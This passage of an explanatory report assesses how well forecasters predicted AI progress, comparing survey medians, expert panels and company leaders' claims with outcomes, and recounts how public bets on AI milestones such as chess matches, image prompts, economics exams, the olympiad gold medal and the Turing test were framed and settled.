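Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest asked its readers to forecast AI's progress over the following year, and 421 people responded. They were mostly junior AI professionals and were unusually bullish, with half expecting that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

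| Subject | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (1 is a human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 | Almost none |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% | 7 points too high |
| Cybench, computer-security contests | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% | 13 points too low |
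| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | Almost none |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low by nearly half |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% | Three times too high |

The benchmark forecasts were good, considering how quickly most of the scores were rising. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast about as well as those who expected them later.

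The forecasters' written reasons help to explain some errors. Many thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores on Cybench, because a model that is good at breaking into computers attracts scrutiny. On revenue, the survey gave forecasters a starting figure of $4.7 billion that was already out of date. Epoch AI estimates that the correct figure was about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that, which was at the high end of forecasters' expectations, gives only $19.2 billion, and revenue grew nearly fivefold.

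Forecasters in the survey also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigned to its own models. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that it would move chemical, biological and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high", and it did. The median forecast on a similar question about persuasion was 40%, but that question was never resolved because OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025 and the survey had no other way to measure the risk.

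### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started a larger exercise in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, reports on monthly surveys of 339 computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in the AI industry. The institute also surveys superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, and plans to continue for three years.

Several of the panel's forecasts are already out of date. In November and December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's post *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader of the post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems.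 GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had together already solved three. The experts' forecast was still years too late, but two extra problems are weak evidence of a leap in ability.

The panel's next big miss happened during a survey. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures the longest software task, in hours of a human expert's time, that a model can complete at a chosen success rate. On 20 April 2026 the record at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

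Todd, who is also on the panel, had forecast that AI systems would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more bullish than most. They scored about 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two passed $100 billion by July.

Todd's conclusion that almost everyone underestimated AI is fair for benchmarks, but his article contains exceptions. He expected the leading companies to have revenue of $225 billion by the end of 2026 and thinks this may be too high. He and most other forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and there hasn't been one.

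The Forecasting Research Institute also made a good forecast of its own, using ForecastBench, its benchmark for comparing AI systems with human forecasters. In October 2025 its *How well can large language models predict the future?* extended a straight line through past scores and predicted that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028. According to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the institute announced in July 2026 that AI had probably drawn level. Superforecasters themselves, when surveyed, had given a median of 2028 for AI beating their benchmark. Good Judgment accuses the institute of summarising that survey misleadingly, in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). The superforecasters' forecast could still turn out to be right, because it was about AI beating their benchmark, not matching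 it.

Even a careful survey's forecasts can be misreported. LEAP first reported that experts saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and writes prize-worthy novels. The survey had actually asked what share of the panel would choose that scenario as the closest match to reality. These are different quantities. For example, someone who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. Anyone using the original wording to score the forecast in 2030 would have scored a probability that the experts never gave. Critics pointed out the error, including titotal in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and the institute corrected the wording, as a discussion under *Introducing LEAP* records.

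### "90% of code"

In the best-known failed forecast of recent years, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) judges that AI had not reached 90% by September 2025, the later deadline for that figure. The website AI Forecast Ledger also marks the forecast as missed in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026).

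Amodei hadn't said whose code he meant. The natural reading is code in general, and by that measure the forecast clearly failed. In October 2025 he said it had come true within Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. That is a much easier target, because Anthropic makes one of the leading AI coding tools and its engineers have good reason to use it heavily. If he had said "at Anthropic" in March, he might have been able to claim that the forecast was correct, though outsiders couldn't have checked.

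Anthropic has since reported, in an October 2026 securities filing, that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. This figure covers one company a year after the deadline, so it doesn't make the forecast correct. It also doesn't settle whether Amodei was right about Anthropic in October 2025, because it doesn't show when Claude first passed 90%.

However, anyone who took the miss as proof that the idea was absurd made a worse mistake than Amodei did. Todd suggests that when AI company leaders say something will happen in six months, we should expect it in six to eighteen. By that rule, Amodei's March 2025 forecast should have come true by September 2026, which fits, at least for Anthropic's own code. But Todd came up with the rule after seeing the results, so it still needs to be tested on forecasts that haven't come due.

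Anthropic predicted in March 2025 that AI systems would match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but says it would have been better to be more precise and to include intermediate predictions that could be checked sooner. The post gives its own testable version of the prediction and puts the chance of such powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%.

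### Who decides on a partial hit

Many people who publish lists of predictions also grade their own. The roboticist Rodney Brooks posted dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel on 1 January 2018, and has reviewed them every New Year since. He labels each event as happening "by" or "no earlier than" a certain year, or not in his lifetime, which he counts as lasting until 2050. He doesn't give probabilities, so nobody can compute a Brier score for his predictions.

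He predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI, beyond deep learning, would emerge between 2023 and 2027. In his January 2024 review, he counted large language models as that thing. They did become the next big thing, but they are a form of deep learning, so a stricter grader would have left the question open.

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions and grades them in the next one. State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 graded forecasts. A partial hit got the direction right but missed a specific condition, such as the size of the event or the company involved. The report never edits the original wording and publishes a reason for each verdict.

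The latest batch had two hits, five partial hits and three misses. Its success rate is 20% if the partials count as misses, 45% if they get half credit and 70% if they count as hits. The report's authors decide which forecasts are partial, and they advise readers to be suspicious of those verdicts. Outsiders have found them strict so far. When they gave themselves five out of ten for their 2024 predictions, the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh thought they could have claimed seven or eight, according to *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions*.

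The 2025 edition of the State of AI Report predicted that opposition to data centres would spread across the United States and sway some of the 2026 elections. The opposition did spread, but the next edition came out before the November vote. The report's *The Calls We Got Right* graded the forecast a partial hit because the effect on the results was still unknown. Leaving the forecast open for another month would have been clearer than counting it as a partial hit.

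Several of the misses were right in substance but too early. In 2018 the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. Its authors graded this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. They rightly left the original grade unchanged.

Independent graders have the same problem, because they also have to choose what to measure. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, and that people should stop training radiologists. AI Forecast Ledger marks the forecast as missed because the number of American radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. The increase is good evidence against his advice, but it doesn't show whether deep learning could read scans better than radiologists by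 2021, which was his technical claim.

*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* makes a similar choice in grading a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. One of his claims, read narrowly, was that the very best models would stay proprietary, which they have. The scorecard uses a broader reading because the essay's policy conclusions depend on it, and invites readers to argue. *Hurtling through 2026* instead put the question of whether AI had met a goal for making an original game to two AI models. They agreed that it hadn't. Asking a model adds a second opinion, though the author still writes the question.

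### How the AI Futures Project graded itself

The AI Futures Project has the most elaborate self-graded forecasting record. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. Co-author Eli Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, and that they accepted a lower chance of being right in exchange for more detail. The scenario's month-by-month dates were therefore not simply the ones they thought most likely.

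In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. They had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion, while its valuation was behind.

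The 65% figure depends on several decisions by the graders. They averaged over categories of prediction, but averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, and the median prediction gives 84%. They also had to choose a baseline for METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete. Progress on that measure was at 104% of the pace of a central trajectory from their 2025 model, but 66% of the pace of the curve they originally published, which contained an error. They disclosed and explained their choices, so readers can pick a different number. By July 2026, with more data, they thought the overall figure was closer to 75%.

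The project also revises its forecasts about every quarter. One milestone it forecasts is the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines.

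In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. The result therefore carried more than 4.6 bits of surprisal, nearly as much as the Olympiad gold medal had for the superforecasters.

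They responded by shortening their forecasts sharply. All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, whereas even Kokotajlo had previously given only a 50% chance of it before 2029. They also wrote that their model had been wrong and listed possible reasons. They changed the date without changing the milestone, which is the opposite of goalpost shifting. But the new forecast relies heavily on an uncertain estimate from METR. If that estimate turns out to be too high, the August forecast may look better than it does now. Both forecasts are public, so readers will be able to compare them.

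### What forecast records leave out

A forecast record can show whether a development surprised forecasters only if they were asked about it. The AI Digest survey covered five benchmarks, four categories of risk, revenue and public concern. None of its questions was about AI solving open problems in mathematics, which became perhaps the most striking development of the following year, so the survey results don't show whether respondents expected it.

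Organisers also tend to ask about existing benchmarks that models still fail. Scores on these tests have plenty of room to rise, but the tests may not measure a model's useful abilities. LEAP partly addresses this by asking panellists in free text what they think AI can't do, then turning the most common answers into forecasting questions for a later survey. An answer that only one panellist gives would still be left out.

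How surprising a result is also depends on the forecast's deadline. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked 277 experts for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040 (*Wave 2*, 2025). The median for 2040 was 60%. If the September 2026 solution holds up, that forecast will have a surprisal of only 0.7 bits. But somebody could believe 60% for 2040 and almost nothing for 2027, and only their 2027 forecast would show how surprised they should be. Todd had given 7% for the end of 2027, which would be 3.8 bits.

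Medians also hide disagreement. On the same question, the most confident quarter of experts gave at least 81% for 2040, and the least confident quarter gave 30% or less. In spring 2026 the median expert expected AGI, on LEAP's definition, in 2050, assuming it arrives this century, but gave a 25% chance of it arriving by 2039. Reporting only the 2050 median leaves out both that uncertainty and the experts who expect AGI much sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute keeps each panellist's answers, and plans to identify the people who did best on questions such as the programming benchmark and see what else they believe.

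## How have public bets on AI milestones been settled?

Unlike a forecast, a bet requires two people to agree on its wording. The odds they accept are also some evidence of what each believes, though less than people often assume.

### What the odds reveal

A bettor who risks *a* to win *b* if AI reaches a milestone needs to give the milestone a probability of at least *a*/(*a* + *b*) to expect to break even. Her opponent stands to win *a* and lose *b*, so if he gives the milestone a probability of *q*, he needs (1 − *q*)*a* ≥ *qb*, which means *q* ≤ *a*/(*a* + *b*). With equal stakes this threshold is 50%, so someone who is 51% sure of the milestone would accept the same terms as someone who is 99% sure.

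Even this assumes that both bettors care only about the money. If the publicity is worth *r* to her whether she wins or loses, her minimum probability falls to (*a* − *r*)/(*a* + *b*). On an even $100 bet, publicity worth $40 to her would lower it from 50% to 30%. Fear of looking foolish after a loss would raise it.

Delay doesn't change the break-even point if both sides pay at the end, because it reduces the value of *a* and *b* equally. It does weaken the incentive to think hard, since few people care much about $100 due in three years. The bigger problem is that money may be worth less to a bettor if she wins. Someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe has little use for winnings that arrive just before it. If she values winnings at a fraction *k* of their normal worth, the minimum probability at which she should bet becomes *a*/(*a* + *kb*). At even odds with *k* = 0.1, that is 91%,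 so she could sensibly refuse the bet even if she thought the milestone 80% likely.

A bet that nobody accepts is therefore poor evidence that nobody disagrees with it. One remedy is for the sceptic to pay upfront, as a kind of loan, which the other side repays with a premium if the world is still in order at the deadline.

### David Levy's chess bet

In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish chess master, beat the AI pioneer John McCarthy in a friendly game at a workshop in Edinburgh. McCarthy said a computer program would beat Levy within ten years, and Levy bet him £500 that none would do so in a match. *The History of Computer Chess Part 5* reports that Levy was earning £895 a year, so the bet was more than half his annual income. Three other AI researchers, Donald Michie, Seymour Papert and Edward Kozdrowicki, joined McCarthy's side, and the total stake more than doubled, according to Chessprogramming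 Wiki's *David Levy*.

The terms had a weakness, because Levy couldn't lose a match he didn't play. The Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* quotes him as writing later that until 1977 no program had been good enough to make a formal challenge worthwhile. He did then play the strongest programs, and in Toronto in August and September 1978 he beat Chess 4.7 by 3.5 points to 1.5, the score given in Chesspedia's *Levy David Neil Lawrence (14.03.1945)*.

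The chess score settled Levy's bet without an adjudicator, but he had trouble collecting all the money. In a February 1979 letter to a computer chess newsletter, he reported that McCarthy, Michie and Papert had paid promptly and with good grace, but that Kozdrowicki had not paid or responded positively to several calls and letters.

Levy won a second, five-year bet by beating the program Cray Blitz in 1984. In 1989 he lost 4–0 to Deep Thought, which had beaten Grandmaster Bent Larsen the year before. McCarthy's prediction that a program would beat Levy came true after 21 years instead of ten, too late to win the original bet, which was only about the date.

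Levy also bet on a chess ending in which one side has a rook and a pawn and the other only a rook. In 1974 he bet the programmers of CHAOS $100 that they couldn't make a computer play it correctly within a year. They paid up at the next tournament, admitting that they hadn't managed to start. In 1977 he made a similar bet with the Soviet programmer Vladimir Arlazarov, for a case of Scotch against a case of vodka, and lost about a year later.

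Ken Thompson, another chess programmer, remembered the 1974 conversation differently, saying in an interview decades later that Levy had claimed computers would *never* play that ending. They may have been recalling separate conversations from the same tournament. The difference matters because Levy's claim was right for the one year but wrong for all time.

### Scott Alexander's five pictures

In June 2022, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could usually draw everything in a request but often combined the parts wrongly. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote that he expected such problems to go away with a few months of research. A commenter called Vitor thought this was naive, because the failures seemed to show that these systems had no internal model of the world. Vitor offered to bet on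 it.

Alexander (2025) reprints the bet's terms in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. On 1 June 2025 the bettors would give the best available image model five prompts and generate ten pictures for each. One prompt described a library scene in stained glass, in which a raven holding a key sat on a woman's shoulder. Alexander would win $100 if, for at least three prompts, at least one picture was "correct in every particular". The pseudonymous writer Gwern would judge any disagreement.

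People graded the prompts several times before the deadline:

| Date | Model | Prompts met |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Best available model | 0 |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 3 according to Alexander, 1 according to professional data labellers |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 according to the labellers |
| December 2024 | Google's Imagen 3 | 3 according to Alexander |
| June 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-4o | 5 according to Alexander; Gwern agreed that he had won |

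In September 2022 Alexander announced that he had won the three-year bet in three months. His readers objected, and Edwin Chen of the data-labelling company Surge asked his staff to look at the pictures. They accepted the cat in a top hat, but the llama had no clear bell on its tail, and the robot standing in for a farmer was holding a basketball that looked more orange than red. Alexander had read his own criterion too generously, and after these outsiders challenged him he withdrew his claim and agreed to wait.

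Users of prediction markets had given a 62% chance that Chen would grant the win by the end of 2023, and some were furious when the strict reading left DALL-E 3 one prompt short. In 2025 Gwern judged colour less strictly and accepted the ball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. This did not affect the outcome, because the other four prompts were enough.

Allowing ten pictures per prompt made the test easier. A model that draws a scene correctly one time in ten has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting at least one of ten pictures right. If the prompts were equally hard and the pictures independent, such a model would satisfy three or more of the five prompts about 77% of the time, so a model that was usually wrong could have met the terms of the bet. GPT-4o did much better, getting its pictures right on the first try.

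Alexander won the bet, but the argument had started with his prediction that the problems would go away within months, and by the labellers' grading the best models still failed 19 months later. He also presents his win as support for a broader view, that what people call understanding is only deeper pattern-matching. Five prompts are too few to settle that, and he reports that GPT-4o still got a longer request wrong, which involved a fox, a basketball, a newspaper and the raven with its key.

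### Seven milestones against short timelines

In the spring of 2022, a post on the forum LessWrong said there was a better than 30% chance that AI would reach extremely dangerous levels of capability within three to seven years. Matthew Barnett, who later researched AI trends at Epoch AI, and Tamay Besiroglu thought this was strongly overstated and offered to bet up to $1,000 against it. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, listed seven milestones:

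- a score above 80% on every one of the exams that make up the MMLU benchmark;
- a single training run using more than 10³⁰ calculations, or hardware that would cost $1 billion;
- a score above 90% on the MATH benchmark without a calculator;
- a score above 80% on the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark;
- a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad;
- a robot that can wash dishes and put them away without breaking any;
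- a Tesla that drives itself with less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

They bet that no more than one of these would happen by 1 January 2026, at even odds, or by 1 January 2030, at three to one in their favour. Two people accepted. Tomás B. put up $500 against their $500 for 2026, and Nathan Helm-Burger put up $1,500 against their $500 for 2030.

The 2030 bet shows how easily outsiders can misread odds. To expect to break even, Helm-Burger had to be at least 75% sure that two or more milestones would be reached, while Barnett and Besiroglu needed only a 25% chance that they wouldn't be. Barnett was publicly betting against short timelines, but he said when the bet was made that he would probably lose and had taken it because the odds were good. One critic pointed out that the offer didn't contradict the original post, because someone who puts the chance of imminent danger at 30%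 needn't put the chance of anything on the list at 75%. Barnett and Besiroglu argued that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who gave AGI a 30% chance should find them much more likely.

The bettors had defined the resolution criteria carefully. Yudkowsky's panellist had named dish handling by a robot as something AI couldn't do soon, without saying how often the robot had to succeed. The bet required an error rate below 1% and a time under 120% of the human average, with evidence showing how long the robot took to unload and stack at least ten dishes. In a dispute, the bettors would ask the first author of the robot paper whether the system qualified. This favoured the side betting on the robot, since researchers rarely understate what their own robots can do.

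The mistakes were in the choice of milestones. When a new model did far better than expected on MATH in mid-2022, Barnett lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030. He downloaded the dataset and read the problems himself only after that, and found that many required little more than putting numbers into a formula. The previous record of 6.9%, which had made the benchmark look hard, came from a version of GPT-2, which was already an old and small model.

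Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu conceded that December. The written criteria had not clearly been met when Barnett conceded. He doubted, for example, that GPT-4 had exceeded 80% on every MMLU exam. But he expected to lose, and thought that if he won, it would probably be on a technicality. One of the winners accepted the money from both men but reserved the option to reverse the payment if AI progress turned out to be slow. Traders in Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* at one point gave the pair an 8% chance of winning.

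In his explanation, Barnett found fault with six of the seven milestones. Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so 80% was less impressive than it looked. Incorrect programs could pass the APPS tests. The computing milestone required only that an existing trend continue for another three and a half years. Most human drivers cover more than the driving milestone's 100,000 miles in a lifetime. He still thought they had been right about the dishes milestone.

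On the strict definition, Barnett didn't shift the goalposts, because he conceded and paid, although a loser who says that the test was too easy may well be shifting them. When he took the bets, he had already written that there was a huge gap between doing well on benchmarks and having a large effect on the economy, so he didn't invent that distinction to excuse the loss. He also changed his mind about more than the benchmarks, moving his median date for AI radically transforming the human condition from around 2070 to 2047 over about two years.

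Barnett's reaction to the MATH result is more open to criticism. He said it showed the dataset was easy, not that language models were surprisingly good at mathematics. One reader replied that if models had been able to do this all along, Barnett had underestimated them, which was also a reason to expect faster progress. The reader offered a second bet, replacing MATH with something Barnett thought was a better test. Barnett declined, saying he had been careless the first time and didn't want to do the research for a replacement.

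Few people had taken the original offer, which later surprised Barnett, since anyone who knew the benchmarks could have seen that the predictions were poor. One commenter suspected that people who talked about short timelines didn't really believe in them. Barnett thought it was because most readers hadn't looked closely at the benchmarks either. Another reason is that even somebody certain of winning would have earned only 33% over nearly eight years on Helm-Burger's terms, or about 3.8% a year.

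### Six economics exams

In his next bet, Barnett switched sides and bet on AI succeeding. In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan reported that ChatGPT had got a D on his latest labour economics midterm. Caplan thought that at least 95% of new technologies deliver far less than promised. *AI Bet!* (Caplan, 2023) gives the terms he agreed with Barnett. By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses, with one attempt at each. Barnett wins $500 if it gets an A or A-minus on at least five, and otherwise Caplan wins the $500.

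Caplan grades the answers himself, which looks like a conflict of interest. To limit it, Barnett can appeal to the economist Alex Tabarrok, or to another economist both men accept. That economist can throw out a flawed or unfairly graded exam and replace it with an earlier one. If Tabarrok throws out more than four, the bet is cancelled. Barnett paid his $500 at the start, so Caplan won't have to collect it if he wins.

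Three months later, a reader gave the same midterm to GPT-4. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan gave it 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. He had expected perhaps a C that year and a mix of As and Bs by 2029. He suspected that his blog post about the first attempt was in the model's training data, but friends assured him that it wasn't. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett graded the answers separately and reached the same result, though he wasn't yet sure that GPT-4 could win the bet. Caplan then gave GPT-4 a different exam, which he hadn't discussed on his blog, and reported the result in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*.

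Caplan admitted that he had been wrong to rely on base rates, but he didn't concede. He gave himself a 10–15% chance of winning by luck, and noted that inflation was reducing the real value of what he would have to pay. Since he already had Barnett's money and would owe no more in 2029 than in 2023, waiting cost him nothing. Barnett had conceded his own bet that same month, although its criteria were still unmet. Both men had publicly changed their minds but only Barnett had paid, so whether a bettor concedes depends on their manners as well as their beliefs.

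The bet is formally still open. Before GPT-4 came out, Caplan's readers had questioned what the bet would prove, because passing exams isn't useful work in itself. One of them argued that performance in school is weak evidence of performance in a job. Given that timing, nobody can dismiss the objection as an excuse for GPT-4's A.

### The olympiad gold medal

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about how likely an AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In November 2021 Christiano at first thought this was out of reach, but he raised his estimate to 8% after looking up past problems and medal thresholds. Yudkowsky said at least 16%. In February 2022 Christiano published both numbers in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. They bet no money, but Christiano wrote that Yudkowsky would earn one bit of "epistemic credit"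 if an AI won gold.

That figure is the difference between their surprisals, log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1. A gold medal doubles an observer's odds in Yudkowsky's favour. Someone who had trusted the two equally should now put 67% on Yudkowsky, and someone who had favoured Christiano by four to one should now favour him by two to one. Without a gold medal, Christiano would have gained only log₂(0.92/0.84), about an eighth of a bit. It would take four or five such independent results to reach odds of 20 to 1.

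In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced systems that had solved five of that year's six problems, scoring 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. Given their forecasts, the result should have surprised Yudkowsky by 2.6 bits and Christiano by 3.6. A commenter under Christiano's post later reported that Manifold's market on the question had resolved to yes, and that Christiano had confirmed it.

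One bit is probably too large an update. Another commenter argued in 2022 for almost no update, because neither man had spent much time on the question. Christiano agreed this was reasonable, since the comparison was between a few hours of thought on each side, not their whole theories of AI. Yudkowsky had also picked the topic from their many disagreements, and Christiano would have preferred one on which Yudkowsky held the more extreme view. They looked for one but found none they could settle in time.

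The two forecasts also covered slightly different events. Christiano's 8% was for an AI built before the olympiad it entered. Yudkowsky had spoken of the "technical capability existing by end of 2025", and had dismissed a requirement that the system be open source as a foolish obstacle. Manifold traders argued over whether a new model could settle the bet by attempting the 2024 problems, if it had never seen them. Christiano ruled that out. He later wrote on Manifold, before the 2025 contest, that he would have given about 10% to a version in which systems could attempt the 2025 problems until the end of the year. With that figure, the ratio between the forecasts is 1.6 instead of 2, which would move an evenly divided observer to 62%.

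In the same statement, Christiano set out what he would accept. A system had to finish each day's problems in 4.5 hours and would get no partial credit. Its developers could not adjust it after seeing the problems, or make a hundred attempts and report the best. They could grade their own answers if the result looked defensible. This last rule mattered because olympiad officials graded Google's solutions, but OpenAI relied on three former medallists. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) quotes Terence Tao, who warned that extra time, hints or picking the best of several solutions can greatly improve a result, and said he would not comment on results whose methods the developers hadn't disclosed in advance. Christiano's rules covered most of these possibilities, but he still had to trust some of the developers' answers.

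Christiano had also given only a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, problem 6, and neither system solved it. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* therefore calls the outcome not entirely clear-cut. But Yudkowsky never gave a number for that problem, so the result doesn't favour either forecaster. It is more relevant to judging what the medal showed. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any it had solved.

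Other people's bets on the same medal had different rules. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a wager with Michael Vassar that explicitly dropped the open-source condition and named an adjudicator. A cash market with more than 900 traders, listed in Struct's *AI wins Math Olympiad in 2025*, used two named competitions, the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Math Olympiad, to determine whether an AI had won. Late trades priced "No" at 99.9 cents on the dollar. Because the rules differed, Christiano could concede while those traders were nearly certain of "No", even if they all agreed about what had happened.

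### What people disputed

Hardly anyone in these cases disputed the chess scores, pictures or exam answers, which everyone could see. While the outcome was still in doubt, people argued about wording, such as whether an orange ball was red or whether the previous year's olympiad counted. Once a result was overwhelming, the wording mattered much less, and people argued instead about what the test had meant.

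None of the losers whose reactions are known claimed that the criterion had been something else. Barnett said he had chosen bad tests, and Caplan said he had used a bad rule of thumb. Only Christiano had written down beforehand how much a loss should change his other beliefs, which makes it much harder to decide afterwards that the test never mattered. In 2022 he wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, with a smaller change if the hardest problem remained unsolved.

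The people who make these bets mostly enjoy betting and have friends who would notice if they didn't pay, so they are probably more willing than average to admit they lost. The outcomes are also a skewed sample, because a sceptic can concede as soon as AI reaches the milestone but has to wait until the deadline to win. At any given time, settled bets will therefore overrepresent sceptics' losses, and bets still running will overrepresent those that sceptics may yet win.

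## Which long-running bets are still open, and what will decide them?

Apart from Caplan's bet on economics exams, three well-known bets against AI still seem to be open in December 2026. In 2002, Mitchell Kapor bet Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has bet that AI will not be able to do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The mathematician Daniel Litt has bet that AI will not write top-level mathematics papers by 2030, though he said in February 2026 that he expected to lose.

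### The Turing test bet of 2002

The 2002 wager is the first entry on Long Bets, the Long Now Foundation's website for bets lasting years or decades. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) puts the stakes at $20,000. If Kapor wins, the money will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which he co-founded. Otherwise it will go to the Kurzweil Foundation. Gwern's *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* explains that Long Bets requires even odds, which is why each man put up half. The stakes therefore show only that each thought he was more likely than not to win.

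Kapor argued that people learn mainly by living in a body, and that most of what they know about physical and emotional experience is tacit, so nobody has written it down. He concluded that a computer that learned from scanned books would never pick it up, and that a clever judge could expose it by asking about ordinary human life. He could imagine a computer getting a perfect SAT score or winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, since those rely on recalling facts.

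Kurzweil argued that computing power was growing exponentially and that scientists would be able to recreate the brain's powers in machines well within thirty years. He argued that the machines could then educate themselves by reading everything people had written. He also thought that no set of tricks would let a machine pass a properly designed test without fully human intelligence.

Kurzweil expected developers to copy the brain, but they trained language models mostly on text, the method Kapor thought would fail. The bet has therefore become a fairly direct test of Kapor's claim about tacit knowledge.

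The rules appear in Kurzweil (2002), in *A Wager on the Turing Test*, which he prepared in consultation with Kapor:

1. Kurzweil and Kapor, or people they designate, sit on a committee and choose a third member with a middle-ground position. The Long Now Foundation fills any seat they can't.
2. A committee member or the foundation calls a test session and provides one computer. A committee member who calls a session before the final one in 2029 has to find the money for it.
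3. The committee picks three judges and three human foils, who are people the judges don't know and who compete with the computer to seem human.
4. Each judge interviews all four candidates by text message for two hours each, which makes 24 hours of interviews. The candidates may invent their life stories.
5. Each judge says whether each candidate is a person or a machine. The computer has to fool at least two of the three judges.
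6. Each judge also ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank has to equal or beat the median ranks of at least two foils.

The computer must meet both conditions. If one does so before the end of 2029, Kurzweil wins.

A session consists of at least three such trials, or 72 hours of interviews, but the rules don't say how many trials the computer has to pass, which could decide the bet. If judges couldn't tell the four candidates apart, the computer would meet the ranking condition about half the time, or slightly more because ties count in its favour. If it had an even chance of passing each trial and the trials were independent, it would pass at least one of three 87.5% of the time, at least two 50%, and all three 12.5%. The committee should settle how many passes are required before anyone knows the results.

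### Why passing "the Turing test" doesn't settle it

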